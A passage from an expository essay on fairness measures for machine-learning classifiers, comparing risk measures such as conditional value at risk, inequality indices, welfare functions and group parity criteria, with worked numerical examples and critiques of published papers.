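Value at risk, a common measure in banking, shows why convexity matters. At the 70% level, it is the lowest number that the risk does not exceed with probability at least 70%. Suppose one model gives four equal groups error rates of (0.4, 0, 0, 0) and another gives them (0, 0.4, 0, 0). Both have a value at risk of 0, because three quarters of the population has an error rate of 0. If a designer uses each model half the time, the error rates become (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) and value at risk rises to 0.2, so the score gets worse when the errors are shared more widely.

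Four of the axioms come from *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which calls a risk measure coherent if it satisfies all four. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Kisiala, 2015) lists them as monotonicity, translation equivariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Subadditivity means that the combined risk of two portfolios is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Given positive homogeneity, it is equivalent to convexity. Subadditivity is controversial even in finance, because a merger between banks can create extra risk.

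Aversity and law invariance adapt the list of axioms to fairness. Coherence alone allows the plain average, which aversity excludes, and a measure that always gives one named group extra weight, which law invariance excludes. Williamson and Menon's result that every fairness risk measure is coherent is true by definition, since their axioms include those for coherence. Unlike the malfare axioms, theirs do not narrow the choice to a one-parameter family.

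### Average loss plus a penalty for spread

Williamson and Menon use a theorem by the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev to split every fairness risk measure into two parts:

R(L) = average risk + D(L)

Here D is a deviation measure, which is zero when all groups have the same risk and positive otherwise. Each R has exactly one D, so a designer can choose a penalty for spread and add it to the average.

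By the same theorem, however, R is monotonic only if the penalty D never exceeds the gap between the highest group risk and the average. The standard deviation can exceed this limit. Suppose there are ten equal groups, one with an error rate of 0.1 and nine with 0.4. The average is 0.37 and the standard deviation is 0.09, for a total of 0.46. If the designer raised the first group's error rate to 0.4, the total would fall to 0.40, although no group would gain. Williamson and Menon also exclude the standard deviation, but they wrongly write that it violates convexity. It is convex but violates monotonicity.

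### Conditional value at risk

Their main example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average risk in the worst-off part of the population. The level α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the population left out, starting with the best-off. As α rises, CVaR for the four groups above moves from the average risk to the risk of the worst-off group.

| α | Share of population counted | Weights on groups with 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | CVaR | Penalty D |
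|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.17, 0.17, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.233 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0, 0, 0.375, 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 or more | 25% or less | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

At α = 0.6, the worst-off 40% consists of the whole of the worst group and three fifths of the next one. (Williamson and Menon also give a formula for n equal groups that averages the nα highest risks. It should be n(1 − α), because as printed it approaches the plain average when α approaches 1.)

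Williamson and Menon associate the two ends of the table with Harsanyi and Rawls. CVaR equals the highest group risk when the share of the population it averages over, 1 − α, is no larger than the worst-off group's share. Here that happens once α reaches 0.75, but if the worst-off group made up 1% of the population, α would have to be at least 0.99.

We can also define CVaR as a worst case over group weights, as *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) does, although its α is our 1 − α. CVaR is then the highest average risk an adversary can produce by reweighting the groups, when no group's weight can exceed its population share divided by 1 − α. At α = 0.5 the limit is twice a group's share, so the adversary puts a weight of 0.5 on each of the two worst groups and gets an average risk of 0.3. Minimising this value protects against a change in the population that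 doubles the share of the groups the model serves worst.

CVaR depends only on losses in the tail. At α = 0.5, the error rates of the two best-off groups could both rise from 0.1 to 0.2 without changing CVaR. One remedy is to minimise a weighted average of CVaR and the ordinary mean, as *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) does for systems made up of many units.

### Training with CVaR

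Sorting the groups at every step of training would be awkward, but there is a form that avoids it. For n equally weighted groups, the designer chooses a model f and a cutoff ρ to

minimise ρ + 1/(n(1 − α)) × Σ max(L_s(f) − ρ, 0)

where L_s(f) is the average loss of group s in the training data. Groups with risks below ρ contribute nothing to the sum. For the four groups at α = 0.5, a cutoff of 0 gives 0.4, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 0.35, and a cutoff of 0.2 gives 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.3, which is the minimum and equals CVaR. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, so is the whole expression.

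The method also works when the sensitive feature is a number, such as income. But if everybody has a different income, each person becomes a separate group, and CVaR is the average of the largest individual losses. Fan and colleagues had already proposed minimising that average in 2017 to make classifiers robust. Minimising it protects people who are hard to predict, whatever their income.

Williamson and Menon tested CVaR on a synthetic dataset and on Adult, with gender as the sensitive feature. They trained linear models at nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, on 100 random splits that each used 80% of the data for training. As α rose, the difference between the two groups' risks shrank and their average rose. They report these results only in plots. They also compared CVaR with an ordinary support vector machine and a method by Donini and colleagues, and found that CVaR offered a relatively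 good trade-off at suitable values of α.

This evidence is modest because the comparison with other methods uses a single split and measures fairness with the same loss that CVaR minimises, while the method by Donini and colleagues aims for equal true positive rates. In an earlier version of the paper, Williamson and Menon measured the gap in true positive rates and described CVaR as "competitive".

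Two groups are also too few to test what is distinctive about CVaR. In the formula above, every α of 0.5 or more gives the same objective, the higher of the two groups' risks, so the nine levels give only five different objectives. Below 0.5, CVaR is the average plus a multiple of the gap between the groups, so any other penalty on the gap could have the same effect.

### Which axioms differ from malfare

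CVaR and power-mean malfare satisfy most of the same axioms. The table compares malfare at any finite p above 1 with CVaR at any α between 0 and 1.

| Requirement | Malfare | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Only the risks and their weights count | Yes | Yes |
| Small changes in the risks never cause a jump | Yes | Yes |
| Doubling every risk doubles the measure | Yes | Yes |
| If every group has risk r, the measure is r | Yes | Yes |
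| Moving risks closer to the average never raises it | Yes | Yes |
| It never falls when a group's risk rises | Yes | Yes |
| It always rises when a group's risk rises | Yes | No |
| Independence of unconcerned agents | Yes | No |
| Adding a constant to every risk adds it to the measure | No | Yes |

Malfare at these values of p is also convex and averse to spread, so it violates only one of Williamson and Menon's axioms, translation invariance. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.4 in two equal groups, malfare at p = 2 exceeds the average by 0.042. If both error rates rise by 0.5, the excess falls to 0.015, while the CVaR penalty stays the same.

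In exchange, CVaR gives up independence of unconcerned agents. Suppose model A gives two of four equal groups error rates of 0.30 and 0.30, and model B gives them 0.10 and 0.40. The other two groups have the same error rates under both models. If those rates are 0.05, B is better because CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B. If they are 0.35, A is better because CVaR is 0.35 for A and 0.375 for B. In the second case, the group with 0.10 is no longer near the worst-off half, so most of its advantage under B stops counting. Under malfare at p = 2, B is better in both cases. Someone who thinks that a group's claim depends on where it stands among the others may prefer CVaR's ranking.

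The two families overlap only at their endpoints. Both equal the average at one end (p = 1 for malfare, α = 0 for CVaR) and approach the highest group risk at the other, as p grows and α approaches 1. Kisiala notes a similar overlap between CVaR-based norms and the standard vector norms. Strictly speaking, neither the average nor the highest risk satisfies both lists of axioms, because the average violates aversity and the highest risk violates the malfare axioms. Rigobon's exponential formula satisfies both translation invariance and independence, but it is not positively homogeneous.

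### Convex fairness measures

Some researchers study the penalty for spread separately from the average. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2022) requires the penalty to be continuous, symmetric and convex, and to be zero if everyone has the same outcome and positive otherwise. Adding the same amount to every outcome must leave the penalty unchanged, and doubling every outcome must double it. Convexity and symmetry together imply the weak transfer principle.

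The simplest measures in this class sort the outcomes from lowest to highest and take a weighted sum. The weights add up to zero and never decrease along the list. Here are three examples for the risks 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Measure | Weights | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 |
| Sum of gaps between all pairs, counted in both directions | −6, −2, 2, 6 | 2.0 |
| CVaR penalty at α = 0.5 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.1 |

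Tsang and Shehadeh prove that every convex fairness measure is the highest value of such a sum over some set of weights. For four groups, the total distance from the average is the highest of three sums, with weights (−1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5). For the risks above, the sums are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the measure is 0.4. No single list of weights always works, because which list gives the highest sum depends on how many groups are below the average.

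This dual form lets one algorithm handle any measure in the class. It also lets a designer who can't settle on exact weights specify a range of plausible ones and take the worst case. Comparing the sets of weights shows whether two measures differ, since they are equivalent if one set is a multiple of the other. With two groups, every measure in the class is a multiple of the gap between their losses, so the choice of measure matters only with three or more groups.

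Like an inequality index, a convex fairness measure doesn't reflect how well the groups do overall, so the designer has to combine it with a measure of performance. Tsang and Shehadeh let the designer choose any positive multiplier for the penalty, but a large multiplier can make levelling down improve the score. With a multiplier of 1, the average plus the range is 0.5 for the four groups above, but it would fall to 0.4 if every group's error rate were raised to 0.4. Under Rockafellar and Uryasev's limit, the multiplier for the range can be at most 0.25 when there are four equal groups.

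### Several groups and classes

Williamson and Menon compare the groups' overall risks, so one group could suffer mostly false negatives and another mostly false positives without penalty. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, avoid this by measuring risk in three steps.

1. For each combination of true class and group, such as women who earn more than $50,000, measure the risk of the classifier's errors.
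2. Within each class, combine the groups' risks into one number, with a penalty for spread.
3. Combine the classes' numbers in the same way.

The penalty is κ times the average amount by which risks exceed their mean, where κ is between 0 and 1. In the example above, only the last group's risk exceeds the mean of 0.2. It does so by 0.2, so the average excess over the four groups is 0.05 and the measure is 0.25 at κ = 1. Dentcheva and Tian call the risks in the first step contextual and the final measure a systemic risk measure. They prove that the systemic measure is coherent if the measure at each step is coherent.

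This penalty gives small groups much less protection than CVaR can. Even at κ = 1, it never doubles a group's weight, so a group that makes up 1% of a class gets less than 2% of the weight in that class's risk.

They tested this method, CNACR, on Adult and on the public health insurance data in ACSPublicCoverage. For the insurance data, they trained on people in California and tested in eight states. The table shows the lowest true positive rate of any group divided by the highest, averaged over 100 runs, so 1 would mean equal rates. The covariance method, an earlier technique, limits the statistical association between group membership and the classifier's scores.

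| Dataset and groups | Ordinary support vector machine | Covariance method | CNACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adult, three race groups | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Insurance, sex | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insurance, five race groups | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Insurance, ten groups by sex and race | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

On Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, CNACR and the covariance method were statistically indistinguishable. CNACR had a clearer advantage on the insurance data, especially with ten groups. Wrong group labels also had little effect on CNACR. Its ratio fell only from 0.876 to 0.874 when Dentcheva and Tian gave 20% of the training examples in Adult the wrong race.

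They also measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the classifier finds. CNACR scored higher than every other method on Adult. On the insurance data with ten groups, its average score was 0.669, against 0.670 for the ordinary classifier, and Dentcheva and Tian conclude that the gain in fairness came at "essentially no cost". But the score rose in five states and fell in the other three, including a drop from 0.675 to 0.640 in Texas.

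Whether the penalty on differences between groups produced the fairness gains is less clear. Dentcheva and Tian varied each κ from 0 to 1 in 20 further runs. On Adult, raising the penalty between groups increased the ratio from 0.85 to 0.95 for sex and from 0.76 to 0.84 for race. On the insurance data it had almost no effect, and the improvement came from the penalty between classes, which compares people who have public insurance with people who don't. One possible explanation is that this penalty raises the true positive rate in every group, since people with public insurance are the smaller class in California. Higher rates have a ratio closer to 1 even when the gap between them is the same. For example, the ratio is 0.8 for rates of 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.875 for rates of 0.7 and 0.8.

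## Equality or better outcomes for all: axioms that conflict

No measure can satisfy all the most attractive axioms from the four families, because some of them contradict each other. The clearest conflict is between zero-normalization, which the inequality indices satisfy, and monotonicity, which the welfare functions satisfy.

1. By zero-normalization, benefits of 1 for everyone and benefits of 0.8 for everyone both score 0.
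2. By monotonicity, benefits of 1 for everyone must get the better score, because everybody gains when benefits rise from 0.8 to 1.

Weakening monotonicity doesn't help. Suppose we only require that the score never gets worse when someone gains and nobody loses. Then (1, 2, 4) is at least as good as (1, 1, 1) and no better than (4, 4, 4). Zero-normalization gives the two vectors with equal entries the same score, so (1, 2, 4) must have that score too. The same argument works for any other vector, so every classifier would score as perfectly fair.

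Heidari and colleagues drop zero-normalization and keep the other axioms they list for generalized entropy. A monotone measure can still have a natural scale. For example, under the two scaling axioms Cousins adopts, the measure equals 0.8 when everyone receives a benefit of 0.8.

### The levelling-down objection

Which axiom to give up depends partly on whether inequality is bad in itself. In *Equality or priority*, Parfit (1991) distinguishes telic egalitarians, who think it is, from deontic egalitarians, who object to inequality because it is unjust. He raises the levelling-down objection against the telic view. If equality is valuable in itself, making the better-off as badly off as everyone else is an improvement in one respect, even if nobody gains. Parfit instead proposes the priority view, or prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is,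 but that gaps between people don't matter in themselves.

An inequality index measures only inequality, which telic egalitarians consider bad in itself. A power mean with p below 1 fits the priority view, because it comes from a sum in which the value of a gain depends only on how well off the recipient is.

The philosopher Larry Temkin defends the telic view by accepting the conclusion. The objection seems to rest on a principle called the Slogan, which Marc Ramsay (2005) describes in *Utilitas*. It holds that one situation can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Temkin rejects the Slogan, and his central example is proportional justice, the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. If murderers end up happier than saints, that seems bad in one respect, even if making the murderers less happy would help no one.

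*Prioritarianism* (2014), a survey article, describes two other replies. Tom Christiano argues that anyone who wants people to have equal amounts of something must think that more of it is better than less, so a levelled-down world isn't better even in purely egalitarian terms. An egalitarian who agrees with Christiano would reject zero-normalization. Ingmar Persson and Campbell Brown argue that the objection also applies to the priority view. On Temkin's account of Persson's argument, both views are impersonal, so the idea behind the Slogan counts against both. For example, giving a benefit extra weight because it goes to a badly off person doesn't benefit that person any further. Their reply challenges the philosophical case for preferring priority to equality, but it doesn't affect the rankings, because a monotone measure never favours levelling down.

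Temkin also claims only that levelling down is better in one respect. An egalitarian who cares about welfare too can think it is much worse overall. His argument is a reason to measure inequality, but not to minimise it without considering anything else.

Proportional justice is especially relevant to classifiers whose benefit function depends on what people deserve. Suppose two loan applicants would both default. Under Speicher and colleagues' benefit function, their benefits are (1, 1) if the bank refuses both and (2, 1) if it lends to one. Monotonicity implies that (2, 1) is better, but someone who believes in proportional justice could reasonably call it less fair. The case for monotonicity is stronger if the gain is something people ought to have, such as a correct diagnosis.

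*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many methods for training fair classifiers level down in practice. Researchers usually measure fairness only by the gap between groups, which the paper calls "strict egalitarianism by default". Suppose a screening program finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, and no available model finds more than 75% in the second group. Equal detection rates then require lowering the first group's rate to 75% or less. The program would miss at least 15 more of every 100 cancers in the first group, and these extra misses would not help anyone in the second.

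Mittelstadt and colleagues object to making the better-off group worse off only to narrow the gap, partly because this can stigmatise the disadvantaged group and weaken solidarity. They don't object when the loss is needed to help the worse-off group. As an alternative, they propose a minimum rate for every group. With a minimum of 75%, the program could keep detection rates of 90% and 75%.

Levelling down might still be justified if the inequality itself does enough damage. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that egalitarians need an account of the different ways inequality can be bad before they can say where their principles apply. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that levelling down can rarely be justified for classifiers, and that researchers in the field don't currently do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

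### Joining equality and welfare: the Atkinson index

Someone who cares about both equality and welfare needs to know how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The economist Anthony Atkinson derived an inequality index from a welfare function to answer this. The starting point is the equally distributed equivalent, the benefit that would produce the same welfare as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For benefits of 1 and 9 and a welfare function that adds square roots, this is 4, because √4 + √4 = √1 + √9. (Heidari and colleagues describe it without the final root, which would give 2, but their formula for the index is correct.)

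When welfare is a sum of benefits raised to the power p, the equally distributed equivalent is the power mean M. The Atkinson index compares it with the ordinary mean μ:

A = 1 − M/μ

For benefits of 1 and 9, A is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. This means that 20% of the total benefit could disappear without lowering welfare, as long as people shared the rest equally. Rearranging the definition gives

M = μ × (1 − A)

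so the power mean is the average benefit, reduced by a percentage that depends on inequality. Cousins notes that economists had already constructed welfare functions by multiplying the mean by 1 minus an inequality index. With the Atkinson index, this method produces a function that the welfare axioms also justify.

With other indices, the same formula can violate monotonicity. If five people each have a benefit of 1, the mean is 1 and generalized entropy at α = 2 is 0, so the product is 1. If one person's benefit then rises to 11, the mean is 3 and the index is 0.89, so the product falls to 0.33 even though no one is worse off.

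If μ is fixed in the formula, M can rise only if A falls, so welfare and the Atkinson index give the same ranking when averages are equal. This requires the welfare function and the inequality index to have matching exponents. For example, (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 4) have the same mean, and generalized entropy at α = 2 is 0.25 for both. But their power means at p = 1/2 are 1.33 and 1.78, so this welfare function ranks (1, 1, 4) higher.

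### Limiting inequality and maximising welfare

If averages differ, a designer could try to combine the two goals by maximising the average benefit while keeping the Atkinson index at or below a ceiling. There is always a ceiling for which this selects a model with the highest power mean. Suppose W has the highest power mean of all the available models, and set the ceiling at W's Atkinson index. Any model with a higher average and an index no higher than W's would have a higher power mean than W, which is impossible. So W has the highest average among the models that meet the ceiling. Cousins argues for a similar result using duality theory and a sufficiently rich set of models, but this direct argument works for any set.

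The designer has to find W before they know where to put the ceiling, because a ceiling set in advance can exclude the better model. Suppose one model has an average benefit of 0.80 and an index of 0.10, and another has 0.95 and 0.11. Their power means are 0.72 and 0.85, but a ceiling of 0.10 on the index rules out the second model, which exceeds it by 0.01.

A floor on welfare doesn't reliably limit inequality either. If the power mean must be at least 1, the formula implies only that A ≤ 1 − 1/μ, so the limit loosens as the average μ rises. Suppose 75% of a bank's applicants would default, and the bank wrongly decides every case by accepting exactly those people and refusing the rest. The benefits are 2 for three quarters of the applicants and 0 for the others, so at p = 1/2 the power mean is 1.125 and the classifier meets the floor, although its Atkinson index is 0.25. Inequality did fall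 as Heidari and colleagues raised the floor in their experiments, but their theorem guarantees this only if the average stays the same.

Tsang and Shehadeh give the Atkinson index as an example of a measure that is hard to optimise. A ceiling on the index, A ≤ c, is easier to handle because it is equivalent to M ≥ (1 − c) × μ. For p below 1, M is concave in the benefits, so in linear regression this constraint is convex, as is a welfare floor.

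### Ratios or differences

People who agree to measure inequality can still disagree about which of two gaps is larger. Relative measures, such as the Atkinson index, depend on ratios, so they don't change when every value doubles. Absolute measures, such as the standard deviation, depend on differences, so they don't change when every value rises by the same amount. The table compares three classifiers by the acceptance rates of two groups. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

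| Acceptance rates | Lower acceptance rate divided by higher | Lower rejection rate divided by higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

The ratio of acceptance rates ranks (0.2, 0.4) as the fairest and (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6) as equally unfair. The difference ranks (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4) as equally fair and (0.2, 0.6) as the least fair. If we count rejections instead of acceptances, the ratio ranks (0.1, 0.3) as the fairest, while the differences stay the same.

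The difference between two groups' rates has the same size whether we count acceptances or rejections. This is an advantage, since accepting 30% of a group and rejecting 70% of it are the same policy. But when rates are low, a small difference can be a large relative disparity. With acceptance rates of 0.01 and 0.03, people in one group are three times as likely to get a loan, yet the difference is the same as for rates of 0.51 and 0.53. Ratios are more informative in a case like this, if the designer has a good reason to count acceptances rather than rejections.

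No useful measure keeps the same value both when we add a constant to every rate and when we multiply every rate by a positive constant. If one did, we could subtract 0.1 from the rates (0.1, 0.3) to get (0, 0.2), then multiply by 5 to get (0, 1), without changing the score. We can turn any other unequal pair into (0, 1) in the same way, so with two groups every gap would count as equally unfair, however small.

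Tsang and Shehadeh report that there is no consensus on whether relative or absolute measures are better, and that the choice often depends on context. They suggest that both types can work as constraints, but that absolute measures may suit designers who add an inequality penalty to another objective. One reason is that the standard deviation of a set of losses has the same units as the average loss, so adding the two makes sense.

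Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, treat fairness as relative. They propose five axioms for measuring how fairly a network shares its resources and construct a family of measures that satisfy them. The family includes entropy, α-fairness and Jain's index as special cases. Tsang and Shehadeh describe the theory as the only earlier axiomatic attempt they know of to unify a class of fairness measures for optimisation.

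Jain's index, from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, is the square of the total divided by n times the sum of the squares. It equals 1 when everyone has the same share. It also equals 1/(1 + 2E), where E is generalized entropy at α = 2, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as the index of Speicher and colleagues. For the ten loan applicants, it is 0.71 under C1 and 0.63 under C2. Jain's index gives every vector of equal shares a 1, so it conflicts with monotonicity in the same way as an index that gives them all a 0.

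α-fairness ranks allocations by the same sums as the power means, with p = 1 − α. Each sum splits into two factors, the total raised to the power p and the sum of people's shares raised to the power p. Only the second factor is a relative measure of fairness. Engineers often say that a larger α is fairer, and Lan and colleagues use their theory to interpret this claim. They also construct another set of axioms that takes efficiency into account, which a measure based only on shares can't do.

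### Common shift instead of common scale

A designer who prefers differences to ratios doesn't have to give up monotonicity. Suppose we keep the other welfare axioms but replace independence of common scale with independence of common shift, so that adding the same amount to everyone's benefit never changes a ranking. The relative value of small gains to two people can then depend only on the difference between their benefits. So the value of a small gain must fall by the same factor for each extra unit of benefit, which makes it an exponential function. The result is the Kolm family:

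K(b) = (1/q) × ln(Σ wᵢ e^(q·bᵢ))

where q is negative and the weights add up to 1. As q approaches 0, K approaches the average, and as q falls without limit, it approaches the lowest benefit. If everyone gains 0.1, K rises by 0.1. Subtracting K from the mean therefore gives an absolute measure of inequality. At q = −10, this is 0.04 for acceptance rates of (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4), and 0.13 for (0.2, 0.6).

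The Kolm family also avoids one of the problems that led Cousins to malfare. Since K allows negative numbers, a designer can define utility as 1 minus the loss, 10 minus the loss or the negative of the loss, and get the same ranking. The formula that Rigobon applies to losses is K with the signs reversed.

The drawback, as with Rigobon's formula, is that a change of units can change the rankings. A designer who switches from proportions to percentages can restore the original rankings by dividing q by 100, but a value of q means nothing unless the designer also states the unit.

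### Ranks instead of separability

Another option is to give up independence of unconcerned agents, as generalized Gini functions do by weighting benefits by rank. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the lowest benefit to the highest, (4, 4, 0) scores 12 and (9, 1, 0) scores 11. If the third person has 10 instead of 0 in both distributions, the scores become 30 and 31, so the ranking reverses.

An egalitarian who cares about relative positions may welcome this. Generalized Gini functions also satisfy independence of common scale and of common shift. Doubling every benefit doubles the function's value, and if the weights add up to 1, adding 0.1 to every benefit adds 0.1 to that value, so neither change affects the ranking.

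The table compares these functions with two inequality measures. The Atkinson index and the power mean have p between 0 and 1, the Kolm function has a negative q, and the generalized Gini weights are positive and strictly decreasing. The standard deviation is an example of a convex fairness measure.

| Axiom | Atkinson index | Standard deviation | Plain mean | Power mean | Kolm | Generalized Gini |
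|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-normalization | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict transfer principle | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of unconcerned agents | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rankings survive a common change of scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rankings survive a common shift | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

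None of the four welfare functions satisfies all of the last four axioms. With at least three people, no continuous, symmetric and monotone function can. By the Debreu-Gorman theorem, any such function that satisfies independence and common scale must rank outcomes by a sum of pth powers or logarithms. A common shift preserves these rankings only at p = 1, which gives the plain mean, and the mean fails the strict transfer principle. Leximin satisfies all four axioms, but only because it isn't continuous.

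### Recent uses

Researchers used all three families of welfare functions in 2026, mostly for allocation problems. In *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026) study a decision-maker who repeatedly hands out scarce resources, such as tutoring slots, while learning how much each person gains from them. Their method works with power means, Kolm functions and generalized Gini functions.

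The method relies on monotonicity. If each person's true utility lies in a known range, a monotone welfare function lies between its value when everyone is at the bottom of their range and its value when everyone is at the top. An inequality index can fall outside the corresponding bounds. If two people's utilities both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the index is 0 when both are 0.4 or both are 0.6, but it is above 0 when one is 0.4 and the other 0.6.

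In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) apply generalized Gini functions to machine replacement and to taxi dispatch and pricing in New York. They prove that when all participants are interchangeable, the choice of welfare function doesn't affect the best policy. Randomly swapping the drivers' roles gives each driver the average expected reward. This never lowers welfare if the function is symmetric and concave, and when everyone has the same expected reward, welfare equals that reward. The designer can therefore maximise the average among policies that treat drivers interchangeably. The result concerns expected rewards, so some drivers may still earn more than others. It also doesn't carry over directly to classifiers, because the people they affect usually differ in ways that matter to the prediction.

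*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* applies a generalized Gini function to agents already trained to maximise total reward. The method leaves the original agent unchanged and adjusts its action probabilities using a separate network that estimates how each action affects welfare. The function's weights depend on how the groups' total rewards rank, so the best next action depends on what each group has received so far.

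Inequality indices remain common in other fields, including electricity distribution. When solar panels produce more power than a local grid can carry, the operator has to limit some households' output. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, show that minimising the Gini index can lead the operator to limit output unnecessarily, and note that the variance and Jain's index can cause the same problem. For two households with utilities of (2, 1), the Gini index is 1/3, and for (1, 1) it is 0. An operator who minimises the index would choose (1, 1), although one household loses and neither gains.

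Matt and colleagues adopt the weak Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone is strictly better off, so this two-household example doesn't violate it. A slightly different example does. Both households are better off with (3, 2) than with (1, 1), but (3, 2) still has a higher Gini index, at 1/5.

Multiplying the mean by 1 minus the Gini index removes the conflict. When averaging the gaps between people, economists usually include each person's zero gap with themselves, which lowers the index for (2, 1) to 1/6. The product is then 1.25 for (2, 1) and 1 for (1, 1). It is a generalized Gini function, with a weight of 3/4 on the lower utility and 1/4 on the higher one.

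Matt and colleagues instead choose the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which measures what fraction of the way each household has moved from a guaranteed fallback towards the most it could get, and maximises the smallest fraction. This rule satisfies the weak Pareto principle but not full monotonicity. If the fallback is 0 and each household could get at most 2, both (1, 1) and (2, 1) score 1/2, so the operator would have no reason to prefer (2, 1).

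## Equal error rates or higher welfare

Group parity criteria conflict with monotonicity in the same way as inequality indices do. A bank satisfies demographic parity whether it accepts 50% of each group or 5%. Defenders can reply that the criteria are meant to detect discrimination, and that a bank that lends to almost nobody may still treat the groups alike.

### The case for parity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some people see fairness as comparative. They ask how a classifier treats one group relative to another, and consider total benefit separately. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) gives this idea a statistical form. Suppose you see only the bank's decisions and guess that accepted applicants belong to group A and refused ones to group B. If the acceptance rates are 40% in A and 30% in B, you are wrong about 60%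 of A and 30% of B, for an average error of 45%. With equal rates, the average would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The gap in acceptance rates therefore measures how much a decision reveals about someone's group, regardless of what the decision is worth to them.

Parity is also easier to audit than welfare. An auditor needs only the number of decisions of each kind in each group, plus the true labels if the criterion concerns error rates. The auditor doesn't have to estimate how much a loan is worth to different people. A regulator can limit the gap between groups and let the bank pursue profit within that limit.

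Finally, parity resembles existing legal tests. Menon and Williamson trace one common measure, the ratio of two groups' acceptance rates, to the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, hiring rates of 30% and 40% raise a concern because their ratio, 0.75, is below 0.8.

### The planner behind a classifier

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) asks whether parity constraints help the groups they are supposed to protect. It treats a favourable prediction as a good that the classifier distributes, so a group's welfare is the share of its members who receive a favourable prediction.

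Hu and Chen translate classification into a problem from welfare economics. A planner has a fixed number of loans and maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, Σ wᵢuᵢ. For any set of predictions, including those of a classifier trained under a fairness constraint, some weights would lead the planner to make the same choices. These weights are supposed to show whose welfare the classifier implicitly favours. In their formula, each person's weight is inversely proportional to what that person would gain from a little more of the good being allocated.

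The formula works for something divisible, such as money. But if people either get a loan or don't, it gives every loan the same value, so the planner would be indifferent among all ways of handing out the same number of loans.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, show how yes-or-no decisions imply limits on the weight given to each person's welfare. Suppose a loan costs 10 to provide, and is worth 20 to Ana and 50 to Ben. If the bank accepts Ana, the implied weight on her welfare is at least 10/20, or 0.5. If it refuses Ben, the weight on his is at most 10/50, or 0.2. The bank is acting as if a gain to Ana matters at least 2.5 times as much as the same gain to Ben. Kasy and Abebe propose these implied weights as a measure of people's social power. The decisions give only limits on the weights, though, and the limits depend on what a loan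 is worth to each person.

Turning a planner's choices into a classifier is harder, because a linear classifier can't produce every allocation. Hu and Chen provide an algorithm that lists all the allocations a linear classifier can produce. The algorithm is practical for 1,000 people and two features, but with 11 features it would need about 10³⁴ steps.

### What happens when the constraint tightens

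Hu and Chen's main results concern a linear support vector machine with a limit, ε, on the covariance between group membership and applicants' scores, where a smaller ε counts as fairer. They conclude that a designer who always prefers the classifier with the smaller ε violates the Pareto principle. This principle requires the designer to rank one classifier at least as high as another if it is at least as good for both groups and for the learner, for whom a lower training loss is better.

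As ε falls, scores change gradually, but a decision changes only when someone's score crosses zero. A small enough tightening usually changes no decisions, so neither group gains, but the training loss still rises and the learner is worse off. If further tightening makes the classifier refuse someone it used to accept, that person's group loses too. Both groups end up worse off if each has more new refusals than new acceptances.

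The case in which no decision changes is less troubling than it sounds, because the training loss can rise without any extra mistakes. A bank that cares about repayments then loses nothing. Hu and Chen also misidentify when decisions change. They treat everyone who falls short of the margin as misclassified, but a support vector machine penalises narrowly correct predictions as well as wrong ones. They therefore count an applicant who would repay and narrowly gets a loan as refused.

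A simpler example shows that everyone really can lose. Suppose a bank must apply the same cut-off to two groups of 100 applicants.

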